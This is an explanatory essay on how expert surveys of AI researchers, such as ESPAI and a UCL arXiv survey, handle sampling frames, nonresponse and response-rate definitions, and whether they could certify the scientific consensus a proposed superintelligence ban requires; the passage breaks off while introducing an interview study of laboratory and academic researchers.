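# Sampling and nonresponse in expert surveys meant to certify AI safety

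## What would a survey have to show before a ban on superintelligence could be lifted?

An expert survey collects the judgements of people who work in a field, usually on a question that nobody can yet settle by experiment. Researchers have surveyed AI experts since the 2010s, mostly to learn when AI might match human abilities and how likely very bad outcomes are. More recently, a campaign has sought to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform all humans on essentially every cognitive task. If the prohibition is to end once scientists agree that the technology is safe, someone will have to find out whether they agree, possibly through these surveys.

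The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch the same day. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, and they set two conditions for lifting it. The first is a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and the second is strong support from the public. The only other text is a short paragraph of context. More than 15,000 people had signed by the end of the first day, according to the Institute, and the Center for AI Safety soon put the number at over 50,000. The Statement's page later listed 71,390 signatures in an undated count, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

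The Institute has made some effort to measure the second condition. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the press release for the launch, includes a US poll in which 64 percent held that nobody should develop superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. Another national survey, the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), presented 1,004 likely voters with opposing statements about AI in February 2026. The press release includes no matching poll of scientists, although the 64 percent in effect deferred to them on safety and control.

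### The missing measure

The Statement does not define "broad scientific consensus". The scientists whose opinion counts could be machine learning researchers, specialists in AI safety or scientists in general. The Statement also does not specify how many of them must agree or which body would count them.

Even the claim that experts must agree on has changed. The Statement requires a consensus that superintelligence "will be done" safely, while the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 requires a consensus that it "can be done" safely. The newer wording concerns what is technically possible, whereas agreeing to the older wording also means predicting how companies and governments will behave. A researcher who trusts the methods may well distrust the people using them. The wording therefore affects whom to survey, since a machine learning theorist has no special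 knowledge of how firms act under competitive pressure.

Critics immediately objected to the statement's vagueness. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi, collects the exchange. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, argued that any workable version of the prohibition "would not feel nice to sign". He said he would have kept quiet about a call never to build superintelligence. He objected to waiting until somebody had proved it safe, because he could not see how existing research would proceed under such a rule. The writer Scott Alexander replied that people can declare a shared aim first and work out the plans afterwards. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, pointed out that campaigners rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour".

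Tegmark's analogy is a fair defence of signing, but a weaker defence of the clause on lifting the prohibition, because legislators had to settle on ages and hours before inspectors could enforce anything. Similarly, people can campaign for a prohibition without knowing what a consensus is, but nobody can lift it on grounds of consensus without first deciding what counts as one.

The most detailed attempt to turn the Statement into a working instrument is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues quote the Statement and propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would cap the scale of AI training. Their possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include "an established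 consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods", meaning methods for making a superintelligent system pursue the goals its developers intend. The other conditions are a field of alignment research that has solved the problems it takes on for several years, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project. Requiring a track record improves on the Statement because outsiders can check it without polling anyone. But Scher and colleagues leave the details open to debate and, like the Statement, don't specify whose consensus would count or how much agreement it would require.

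Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to halt the building of data centers on 25 March 2026 (U.S. Senate, 2026). The draft of that bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), includes the Statement's demand among its findings, but scientists would have no role in ending the moratorium. It would end when Congress passes certain laws on AI and expressly terminates it.

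In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar followed with a bill to ban superintelligence itself. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes this ban as permanent. Only the accompanying pause on other advanced AI would end, once a new federal agency had safety rules in place. In their summary of the plan, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose a board of AI experts to give the agency independent scientific and technical advice, but they do not ask the board to establish whether the field agrees.

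In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a similar bill on 8 September 2026. The government does not support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). ControlAI, the campaign group behind the bill, published a full draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which has no procedure for lifting the ban. The closest the draft comes to a test of expert opinion is on a much smaller question, whether an AI system's improvement in a dangerous skill, such as hacking, is "material". The answer depends on what one hypothetical expert, "a person with relevant expertise", would conclude from the available evidence.

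So the bills either leave the prohibition open-ended or keep the decision to end it with the legislature. A parliament may reasonably prefer that. But anyone who wants to keep to the Statement's condition still needs a way to learn what scientists think.

Signatures on an open letter would not be enough to show that a ban could be lifted, because they record only agreement. Nobody knows how many people read the Statement and declined to sign, so we can't calculate the share who agree with it. A survey team puts the same question to everyone on a list, so it can report the share who disagree as well as the share who agree, and it can repeat the survey a year later. That makes a survey a natural candidate, though governments could also turn to expert panels, reviews of the scientific literature or statements by national academies. Below, "certifying survey" means a survey whose result would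 count as evidence that the safety condition for lifting a ban has been met.

### A survey of 1,000 researchers

Suppose a country has 1,000 AI researchers, and a survey team wants to know how many of them agree that superintelligence will be developed safely. The 1,000 researchers are the **target population**, the group whose opinion the team claims to report. No register of them exists, so the team uses a recent conference's author list as its **sampling frame**, the list from which it draws the people it invites.

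The list has 850 names. Of these, 800 belong to the target population and 50 do not. Those 50 might include a student who has since left the field or a doctor who supplied data for a single paper. The other 200 researchers in the country are missing from the list, perhaps because their employers do not let them publish. **Coverage error** is error caused by a frame that leaves out part of the target population or includes people outside it.

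The team now picks 425 names at random and writes to them. Twenty-five turn out to be outsiders, which leaves 400 eligible people. Eighty of them take the survey. The other 320 are cases of **unit nonresponse**, where an invited person does not take the survey at all. Of the 80 who take it, 20 skip the safety question or drop out before they reach it, which is **item nonresponse**. The team ends up with 60 answers to the question it cares about.

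The **response rate** is the share of eligible invited people who answer, here 80 out of 400, or 20 percent. It means little unless readers know who was counted. For the same survey, the team would report 19 percent if it forgot to remove the outsiders, and 15 percent if it counted only those who answered the safety question. These figures are realistic, since the large surveys of machine learning authors have had response rates of about 15 to 21 percent.

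Suppose 48 of the 60 agree that development will be safe. The headline is 80 percent. In an imaginary country it is possible to look behind the headline, and there the figures might run like this:

| Group | People | Agree | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | 1,000 | 440 | 44% |
| Members of it on the list | 800 | 400 | 50% |
| Eligible people invited | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Answered the safety question | 60 | 48 | 80% |

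The 30 points between the last two rows are **nonresponse bias**, the error that arises when respondents and nonrespondents hold different views. (The 20 who skipped the question count as nonrespondents.) A low response rate does not produce this error by itself. If the 60 had been evenly split, like the 400 people invited, the team would have got the right answer for the list even though only 15 percent of the eligible people it invited answered the question. The size of the bias depends on how many people are missing and how much their views differ from the respondents', and the team can see only the first in its own data. Coverage error accounts for the other six points, between 50 percent and 44, because the researchers missing from the list are more doubtful than those on it. With other invented numbers, either error could run the opposite way, or the two could partly cancel.

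The team will probably publish a margin of error beside its 80 percent, and a reader could take that for an allowance for all of this. It measures only **sampling error**, the chance difference between a random sample and the group it came from. A different draw of 425 names would have given a slightly different result, and the margin indicates how different. For a share *p* based on *n* answers, the usual 95 percent margin is

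1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* at 0.8 and *n* at 60, this comes to about 10 percentage points, so the team would report something between 70 and 90 percent. The true figure is 44 percent. The calculation is correct, but its only inputs are the share who agree and the number of answers, so it can't account for the 200 researchers missing from the list or the 340 invited people who didn't answer. The formula treats the 60 as a random draw from the whole profession, but they are the people who chose to respond out of 425 names drawn at random.

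Sending more invitations would not help. If the team invites everyone on the list and people behave as before, it gets 120 answers from eligible researchers, 96 of whom agree. The margin of error shrinks to about 7 points, but the result is still 36 points too high. Because the team no longer draws names at random, there is no sampling error, which is what the formula for the margin is meant to measure. The formula leaves out all the error that remains.

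### Worry and near-agreement

How much these errors matter depends on the claim. So far, people have mostly used surveys of AI researchers to show that a substantial number of them are worried. Scher and colleagues, for example, cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In it, 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI able to outperform humans at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, so they only need to show that many informed people think the risk is that large. Nonresponse can weaken this claim but not easily refute it. If all the researchers who didn't respond were unworried, the worried ones would make up a smaller share of the field, but their number and their reasons for worrying would be the same.

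To certify safety, a survey has to show that nearly all researchers agree development will be safe, which is much harder than showing concern. Even if respondents strongly agree, dissenters may be among those who never replied, so the survey team would need to know something about the nonrespondents. A response rate that is good enough for showing concern can therefore be useless for showing near-agreement.

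A majority for safety is hard to describe as a consensus that development will be safe if a large minority of the field still expects disaster, and it would give a cautious government little reason to proceed. "Broad" is an elastic word, and could be read as asking for less than this, perhaps for a solid majority. Scher and colleagues write of "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophic misalignment is a significant threat, and the 38 percent is part of the evidence they list. The Statement leaves room for some dissent, but it seems unlikely that its signatories meant a minority that large.

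The Statement keeps the prohibition in place until the consensus exists, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to lift it. An inconclusive survey would leave the prohibition in place, and any unexplained nonresponse would be a reason to wait. The risk is that no survey could ever pass. A reader of Zvi's post asked whether any technology in history had met the Statement's two criteria, and suspected that they were an excuse to stop AI more or less forever. If no survey team could meet the standard, given that researchers are busy and don't have to reply, the criteria would have that effect whatever the signatories intended.

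## Who has been asked so far, and how many answered?

The closest thing to a certifying survey so far is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, has run four times since 2016. The 38 percent that Scher and colleagues cite comes from its 2023 round. Its organisers ask AI researchers when machines will be able to do various kinds of work, and how good or bad the consequences might be. They never meant the survey to certify anything, but they have put money and effort into getting answers, so their experience is a reasonable guide to what to expect from a certifying survey.

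### Writing to conference authors

Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, and their papers carry their names and often their email addresses. This makes conference papers a convenient sampling frame, though they may leave some researchers out. For the first ESPAI, in 2016, the team wrote to 1,634 people who had published the year before at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the field's leading conferences, and 352 of them, or 21 percent, responded.

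In 2019, a separate group of academics surveyed researchers who had published at the same two conferences in 2018. The group sent the survey to 2,652 people, and 524 (20 percent) took part. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports the policy results. The group's forecasts of AI progress use only 296 of the responses, a little over half.

The next two rounds of ESPAI are the best documented. For the 2022 round, the team contacted a random half of the people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, because it was splitting the addresses equally with another survey. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 738 people answered. That was 17 percent of those contacted, so the team sent about 4,300 invitations.

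In 2023 the team tried to reach everyone who had published the year before in NeurIPS or ICML, which it had already used, or in ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI or the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of these addresses, 1,607 were dead. The team received 2,778 answers from the remaining 18,459, a response rate of 15 percent.

Before the main mailing of the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues tested payment on two pilot groups of about 1,000 people each. They offered one group $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, and offered the other nothing. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. The survey took a median of 16 minutes, so $50 was a high hourly rate, though perhaps not for a well-paid engineer. Katja Grace, who leads AI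 Impacts, puts the cost of paying respondents at around $100,000 in the organization's *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

Most people on the 2023 list received an advance notice, an invitation and four reminders within two weeks. Reminders seem to raise response rates considerably. In the 2022 round, Grace tested invitations with different logos and affiliations, and 8 or 9 percent of people responded to each version. After several reminders the figure was about 17 percent, so roughly half of the answers came from people who had not answered the first email. This is encouraging for anyone planning a certifying survey, because it means that many people who don't answer at first have not decided to refuse.

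Fewer people answer any given ESPAI question than these totals suggest. To keep the survey short, the team assigns most questions to a random 5 to 50 percent of respondents. Only 149 people answered the broadest version of the question about human extinction in 2022, compared with 1,321 in 2023. AI Impacts complains that readers have mistaken such small numbers for people skipping the question. The complaint is fair, because choosing a subset at random adds no bias, but the smaller sample has more sampling error. If half of the respondents held some view, the margin of error would be 8 percentage points for the 149 and under 3 for the 1,321.

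In 2023, 95 percent of those who answered any questions finished the survey, compared with 73 percent in 2022. The FAQ says that not many respondents dropped out, which is right for 2023, but more than a quarter did in 2022.

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024, with an invitation list in the tens of thousands. It had not published the results by 31 October 2025 and does not seem to have done so since. The FAQ lists them as "coming soon". Other researchers still treat 2023 as the latest round. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) compares the answers of 241 language models with those of the 1,321 AI researchers who answered the extinction question in October 2023. A government that wanted to know what the field thinks today would have to rely on answers that are three years old.

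### Longer lists and other ways of recruiting

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) used a much broader sampling frame. They drew it from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before a journal or conference has accepted them. They chose arXiv partly because people in companies and the public sector use it. They collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four sections: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and language processing. These papers had 165,226 authors, including some from social science and some from other sciences that only apply AI tools.

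In June 2024 the UCL team emailed 99,516 of these authors, selected at random. It sent two reminders and offered no payment. Over the next month 7,595 people started the survey and 5,318 completed it. The team analysed the 4,260 completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form. This was more answers than ESPAI received in 2023, but the UCL team's list was five times as long.

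The UCL team describes its approach as similar to that of Luye Bao and two colleagues, who surveyed scientists with AI articles in Web of Science, a database of academic publications. Bao's team wrote only to corresponding authors, each article's named contact, and heard from 2,352 scientists, a response rate of 8 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues invited all authors and had a response rate almost as high, although corresponding authors might be expected to respond more often than their co-authors.

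Smaller surveys have covered narrower fields or used looser criteria for inclusion. In 2022 a team of language researchers surveyed people who had published at computational linguistics conferences. Of a target population of 6,323, 327 took part, or about 5 percent. A 2025 survey on which AI safety arguments experts find persuasive went to 1,090 people who had either a year of postgraduate experience in a machine learning role or at least one accepted paper. About 10 percent responded.

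A 2018 survey by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues is the outlier. It recruited people in person at AI conferences, and about 40 percent completed it. The higher figure is plausible because a request made in person is harder to ignore than an email, and a certifying survey could recruit the same way. But a team recruiting at a conference has no list of everyone it might have approached. The 40 percent is a share of the people the team happened to meet, who had the money and visas to travel and were willing to stop and talk.

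| Survey | Who was on the list | Invited | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | NIPS and ICML authors | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
| ESPAI 2022 | Half of NeurIPS and ICML authors | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% |
| ESPAI 2023 | Authors at six venues | 20,066 (18,459 reachable) | 2,778 | 15% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Authors of AI papers on arXiv | 99,516 | 7,595 started, 4,260 analysed | 7.6% or 4.3% |
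| Survey on AI safety arguments, 2025 | AI professionals and authors | 1,090 | about 110 | 10% |

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports on a more recent survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, meaning work on the most advanced systems. That share can't be compared with the figures in the table without the survey's sampling frame and response rate. It would be important evidence about the field if it came from a random sample of conference authors, many of whom replied, but weak evidence about anyone else if the respondents had followed a link on social media.

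### What counts as an answer?

The table gives two response rates for the UCL survey because the rate depends on what counts as an answer. The UCL team (O'Donovan and colleagues) divided the number of people who started the survey by the number on the mailing list and reported 7.6 percent. AI Impacts divided the number of analysed answers by the same list and reported 4 percent. Counting completed surveys would give 5.3 percent.

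Until recently, there were almost as many ways of calculating response rates as there were researchers, according to *Response Rates Overview* (2022) from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for pollsters in the United States. AAPOR brought some order in the late 1990s with a rulebook, now in its tenth edition as *Standard Definitions* (2023). It sorts everyone in a sample into categories and offers six response rates, RR1 to RR6.

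The six are variations on a single formula. Let *C* be the number of people who complete the survey and *P* the number who answer only part of it. Let *N* be those who belong to the target population but did not answer, and *U* those who did not answer and may or may not belong to it. The general form is

(*C* + *P*) / (*C* + *P* + *N* + *eU*),

where *e* is the share of the uncertain cases that the team believes to be eligible. A team that sets *e* to 1 treats every uncertain case as eligible and gets RR2. If it estimates *e* from evidence, it gets RR4, and if it sets *e* to 0, so that the uncertain cases drop out altogether, it gets RR6. The odd-numbered rates, RR1, RR3 and RR5, are the same three with *P* removed from the top line, so that only completed surveys count as answers.

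Suppose a team emails 1,000 people. Of these, 120 complete the survey, 30 answer part of it, 50 decline, and 800 never reply. If the team counts all 800 as eligible, its response rate is 150 out of 1,000, or 15 percent. If it estimates that three quarters of them are eligible, the rate rises to 19 percent. If it assumes that none of them are, the rate is 150 out of 200, or 75 percent. If it counts only completed surveys as responses, the three rates become 12, 15 and 60 percent. All six are legitimate AAPOR rates for the same survey, and readers can tell them apart only by their labels.

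The UCL team calls its 7.6 percent response rate an RR6, which is the formula that gives the highest rate of the six. But it divided by all 99,516 people on its list, which is the RR2 calculation. The two agree only if there are no people whose eligibility is uncertain. The team was effectively treating everyone on the list as eligible, a cautious choice that makes its rate look lower.

#### Estimating who is eligible

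AAPOR's *Estimating the Eligibility Status of Cases with Unknown Eligibility* (2025) discusses at length how to choose *e*. There are many methods, and AAPOR warns that different assumptions can significantly change the final rates. A simple one assumes that the uncertain cases are eligible as often as the cases the team could check.

The problem hardly arises for ESPAI if the target population is people who published at certain venues in a certain year. Anyone with a paper there is eligible, so *e* is close to 1. The problem does arise if the target population is "AI researchers". In the UCL survey, 32 respondents, under 1 percent of the answers analysed, said that their job did not involve AI at all. The share of such people is probably higher among nonrespondents, because a chemist who once helped with a machine learning paper is less likely to open a survey about AI than someone who works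 on it every day. If so, the true response rate among AI researchers was somewhat higher than 7.6 percent.

A survey that could lift a ban might well be aimed at a group such as "researchers with relevant expertise in AI safety". No public record shows who belongs to that group, so *e* would matter far more than it does for ESPAI. A team could report a respectable response rate by deciding that most nonrespondents were not experts.

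#### Dead addresses and partial answers

The 15 percent response rate for ESPAI 2023 also depends on who is counted. The team left out 1,607 dead addresses, which is common practice and makes sense for measuring how people react to an invitation. But the researchers behind those addresses had still published at one of the six venues in 2022, so their opinions are equally part of the field's opinion. Including them lowers the rate to 13.8 percent, and adding the roughly 1,700 authors for whom the team found no address lowers it to 12.7 percent.

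On the top line, the team counted anyone who answered at least one question. Another 492 people opened the survey but answered nothing. Including them, as the UCL figure includes people who only started the survey, would make the rate 17.7 percent of the working addresses. AAPOR expects a team to decide how much of a questionnaire a person must complete to count as a partial response, and it classes anyone who completes less as a break-off, which is a type of nonrespondent. Answering one question and starting the survey are both very low thresholds. The choice of threshold made little difference to ESPAI in 2023 because nearly everyone who started the survey finished it.

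The published response rate for the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which counts anyone who answered at all, fell from 17 percent in 2022 to 15 percent in 2023. But the share of invited researchers who finished the survey rose from about 12.5 percent to 14.4 percent. The trends differ because counting partial responses raised the rate more in 2022. The fall in the published rate therefore doesn't clearly show that researchers were becoming less willing to take part.

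The response rates that AI Impacts compares, 15 percent for its own ESPAI and 4 percent for the UCL survey, are also calculated differently. The ESPAI figure includes unfinished surveys and leaves out dead addresses, while the UCL figure excludes even some completed surveys and is a share of the whole mailing list. Dividing completed surveys by emails sent gives 13.2 percent for ESPAI and 5.3 percent for UCL. ESPAI's rate is then two and a half times UCL's, rather than nearly four times. The $50 and the extra reminders may account for much of the remaining difference, though the two lists also differ.

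### Is 15 percent normal?

AI Impacts says in its FAQ that the survey's response rate was not low, and calls 15 percent "broadly typical or high for a survey such as this". Grace admits that good evidence on typical rates is hard to find, and says the best general evidence the team found was a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys by M. B. Hamilton. The median response rate was 26 percent. Hamilton also found that surveys with longer invitation lists tended to have lower rates, and that one sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10 percent.

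Hamilton's analysis is weak evidence. It is a white paper written as guidance for industry and hosted on the website of SuperSurvey, an online survey company. It was 20 years old when AI Impacts ran the 2023 round, and people's email habits had changed a good deal in that time. It also isn't about scientists. For them, Grace and colleagues rely on a general remark that low response rates are common in specialised samples, citing a survey of climate scientists.

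All three published rounds of ESPAI had response rates below Hamilton's median of 26 percent, which counts against the survey if the median is taken at face value. The 2023 rate is defensible only because of Hamilton's finding about long lists, and only narrowly. The team sent 20,066 emails, just over Hamilton's threshold, but calculated its 15 percent response rate from the 18,459 that arrived. The 2016 and 2022 rounds went to far fewer people, so the finding doesn't apply to them.

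A long list is also a poor excuse for a low response rate. A researcher who receives an invitation doesn't know or care how many others got one. Long lists probably go with low response rates because a team that writes to 20,000 people has less time and money for each of them and has usually included people with little interest in the subject. The 2023 team could have drawn 2,000 names at random and spent ten times as much on each. It would have had fewer answers and more sampling error, but quite possibly a higher response rate. A certifying survey could also invite a sample instead of everyone.

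Recent surveys of AI researchers are better evidence than Hamilton that AI Impacts' 15 percent response rate is good. Bao's team got 8 percent, the UCL team got 7.6 percent by its own count, and the survey on safety arguments got 10 percent. The survey of language researchers reached about 5 percent of its target population. Zhang and colleagues got 20 percent in 2019, but their list was about an eighth as long as AI Impacts'.

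A 15 percent response rate is therefore normal, or rather good, for researchers contacted by email in the 2020s, and AI Impacts can fairly say so when critics single out its survey as unusually poor. But the comparison only measures how the team performed relative to other teams that faced the same busy people. A government that lacks answers from 85 percent of a field is not helped by the fact that other surveys had 92 percent nonresponse. Still, a low rate does not by itself make a result wrong. AAPOR notes that while the formulas for response rates have become standard, the link between those rates and the quality of a survey "has become much less clear".

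### Three percent and five percent

The UCL survey and ESPAI are used to support opposite sides of the argument over how worried AI researchers are. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 10 percent for one version of the question. The UCL team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and only 3 percent of respondents named existential risk.

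The UCL team sees this as a corrective. Responsible AI UK, a British research programme, published the findings on its website as *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, with the subtitle "Our survey suggests not". Differences in who responded might seem to explain the conflict. Perhaps worried people were more likely to answer ESPAI, or the UCL list reached ordinary researchers whom the conference lists miss.

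Either could be true, but the two figures aren't evidence for either, because they don't conflict. The 5 percent is the median respondent's estimate of a probability, while the 3 percent is a share of people. If every researcher in a field put the chance of extinction at 5 percent, but most worried more about disinformation because they can already see it happening, a survey would produce both results, whoever answered.

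ESPAI's respondents showed a similar pattern. When the team asked some of them in 2023 how much concern various scenarios deserved, false information such as deepfakes ranked first, with 86 percent calling for substantial or extreme concern. Mass manipulation of public opinion came second, at 79 percent. The same sample gave extinction a median probability of 5 percent. A single group can rank misinformation first and still take extinction seriously, so a difference in how respondents were selected isn't needed to explain the UCL result.

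The UCL team's coding also keeps the figure for existential risk low. O'Donovan and colleagues received 3,718 answers to the open question and coded them by hand into 51 categories, so many that even the largest, malicious use, has only 10.6 percent. Existential risk, at 3.4 percent, is separate from alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0), unspecified fears about safety (1.6) and human disempowerment (1.0). An answer saying that AI might escape our control could have gone into any of these five. Together they make up at most 12 percent, because the team sometimes gave one answer more than one code. That is still a small minority, so the UCL team is right that most researchers put something else first. But 12 percent is much more than 3 percent, and it would be the largest group in the table.

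The UCL data show roughly how much a different mix of respondents could have changed the result. About half of the respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI with broad human-level abilities, is inevitable. Of these, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who did not think AGI inevitable. Belief that AGI is inevitable might be more or less common among leading conference authors than among everyone who has posted an AI paper. But even a sample of only believers would have produced about 5 percent, if believers elsewhere answer as these did. To see how much the choice of list matters, one of the teams would have to put both questions to random samples from both lists, with the same payment and number of reminders.

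## Whom do lists of conference authors leave out?

If everyone AI Impacts emailed in 2023 had answered, the team would have known exactly what authors at six publication venues thought, but not whether those authors were the right people to ask. Nobody can measure the coverage error without first deciding whose opinion the survey should report, and the Statement on Superintelligence does not specify this.

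### Who counts as an expert?

Four groups have a reasonable claim to judge whether superintelligence can be built safely: machine learning authors in general, AI safety specialists, staff who build the most advanced systems, and a wider group who study security, society and risk. The groups overlap, but surveying one could easily produce a different result from surveying another.

The case for surveying machine learning authors is that there are tens of thousands of them, they work for many employers in many countries, and reviewers accepted their papers for reasons unrelated to their views on superintelligence. They also know how developers train models, so they are more likely to spot a weak technical argument. But someone can publish a paper on faster image recognition without ever having studied how to control a system more capable than its makers. Grace and colleagues concede that their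 respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack skill in forecasting. A PhD student interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) doubted that most AI researchers even think about what happens when AI automates their own work.

Safety specialists do think about such things, and they know the methods that would have to work. But people often enter the field because they are worried, so a list of specialists partly selects for worry. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, 71 percent of respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave more than a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34 percent of those who had thought little about them. Grace and colleagues can't tell whether thinking about these impacts made people worry or whether people who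 were already worried chose to think about them. If it was mostly the latter, specialists' doubts about safety are weaker evidence, but their agreement that AI is safe would be especially strong evidence, because they took up the subject out of fear.

Staff at the leading AI companies have seen systems that outsiders have not. For example, OpenAI spent six months testing and refining GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear view on what companies would do with models that can do AI research, half expected companies to keep them for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. The objection to using these staff as judges is that their salaries and shares may depend on permission to build the thing they are judging. Drug regulators require a company's trial data but don't let its chemists approve the drug, and a government could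 treat AI companies the same way.

The wider set matters because the Statement requires a consensus that superintelligence *will be* developed safely. Security researchers can judge whether a company could stop thieves from copying a dangerous model, and social scientists know something about how firms behave when a rule costs them money. Risk analysts are used to small chances of enormous losses. But most of these people can't check the technical claims themselves, and it is hard to say who belongs in the set.

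The choice of group can make a large difference. In 2022 Ezra Karger and colleagues asked several groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report medians of 3 percent among AI experts, 2 percent among experts on nuclear and biological risks, 4.75 percent among specialists in existential risk in general, and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The highest median is about twelve times the lowest, though the groups were small, with just 15 general specialists, and the uncertainty ranges for the three kinds of expert overlap.

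Safety specialists and company researchers know the most about whether superintelligence *can* be built safely, and machine learning authors at large are a useful check on both groups. But the Statement's claim is broader, and even a complete list of technical researchers covers the wrong population for it.

### From proceedings to a mailing list

To build a list from conference proceedings, a team chooses some venues and a year, copies the author names from every accepted paper, and merges the duplicates. Many people publish at several venues. People who opened the 2023 survey had published at an average of 1.3 of the six venues. If that is typical, the six author lists would have contained about 28,000 entries for some 21,800 people before merging. Drawing entries at random from the unmerged lists would give someone with papers at three venues three chances of selection. Merging can also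 introduce errors, because two researchers called Wei Zhang can be combined into one entry, and a researcher who spells her name two ways can remain listed twice.

The team then has to find email addresses. Grace and colleagues looked in the papers, other AI publications and elsewhere. Addresses go out of date quickly in a field with many students, who often lose their university accounts when they leave. A disproportionate share of the 8 percent of addresses that failed in 2023 therefore probably belonged to people who had recently changed jobs, some of them to join AI companies.

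The list also gives equal weight to a student who ran the experiments for one paper and then left research, and to someone who has led a field for 20 years. A team could require several papers or a minimum number of citations, but in 2023 that would have changed little. About 58 percent of all respondents gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 59 percent of those with at least 1,000 citations and 56 percent of those with at least 10,000.

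Leaving out people who don't publish is a bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that their 2019 list might underweight industry researchers who focus on products. For a survey meant to certify safety, the most important people missing are laboratory staff whose work has become a trade secret. An engineer who has spent three years training unreleased models may know more about their behaviour than almost anyone, yet have no conference paper in the year the list covers. Longer lists only partly solve this, since even the University College London team could find only people who had posted a paper on arXiv.

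### A list that moves to China

A team that uses the same rule every time will still get different kinds of lists. NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers in 2025, with 25,677 authors. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced more than 10,000 of them for the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026. They found that China had overtaken the United States as the country where the most of these authors work.

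| NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work in China | 27% | 41% |
| Work in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Took their first degree in China | 46% | 57% |

Only 13 percent of the 2025 authors earned their first degree in the United States. Peking University now ranks first among institutions, as Google did in 2022.

A new survey round drawn by the 2023 rule would include more researchers trained in China, which could change the results even if no one changed their mind. In ESPAI 2023, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia gave a median 10 percent chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, while those from Europe and North America gave 5 percent. The Asian group also expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years sooner than the rest. Respondents in a new round might therefore be more worried overall. However, Grace and colleagues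 did not separate China from the rest of Asia in these figures, and some of the interviews by Field and colleagues suggest the opposite, because people who knew the Chinese research community described widespread doubt there that AI progress could become explosive.

Researchers can also be missing from a survey's results even when the surveyors have their names. Zhang and colleagues excluded respondents who did research in China from a comparison of trust in the American and Chinese militaries because there were so few of them.

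The shift is also a political problem. The US government might not accept a safety certificate based on a list with more people working in China than in the United States. The Chinese government would have equally good reason to reject one based on the staff of American laboratories. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty relies on both governments, so a purely national definition of "researcher" would not work.

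### Inside and outside the laboratories

The best evidence that laboratory staff see things differently comes from Field and colleagues, who interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked for frontier companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits. The interviews were mainly about the automation of AI research and the possibility that it would lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a better one faster than the last did.

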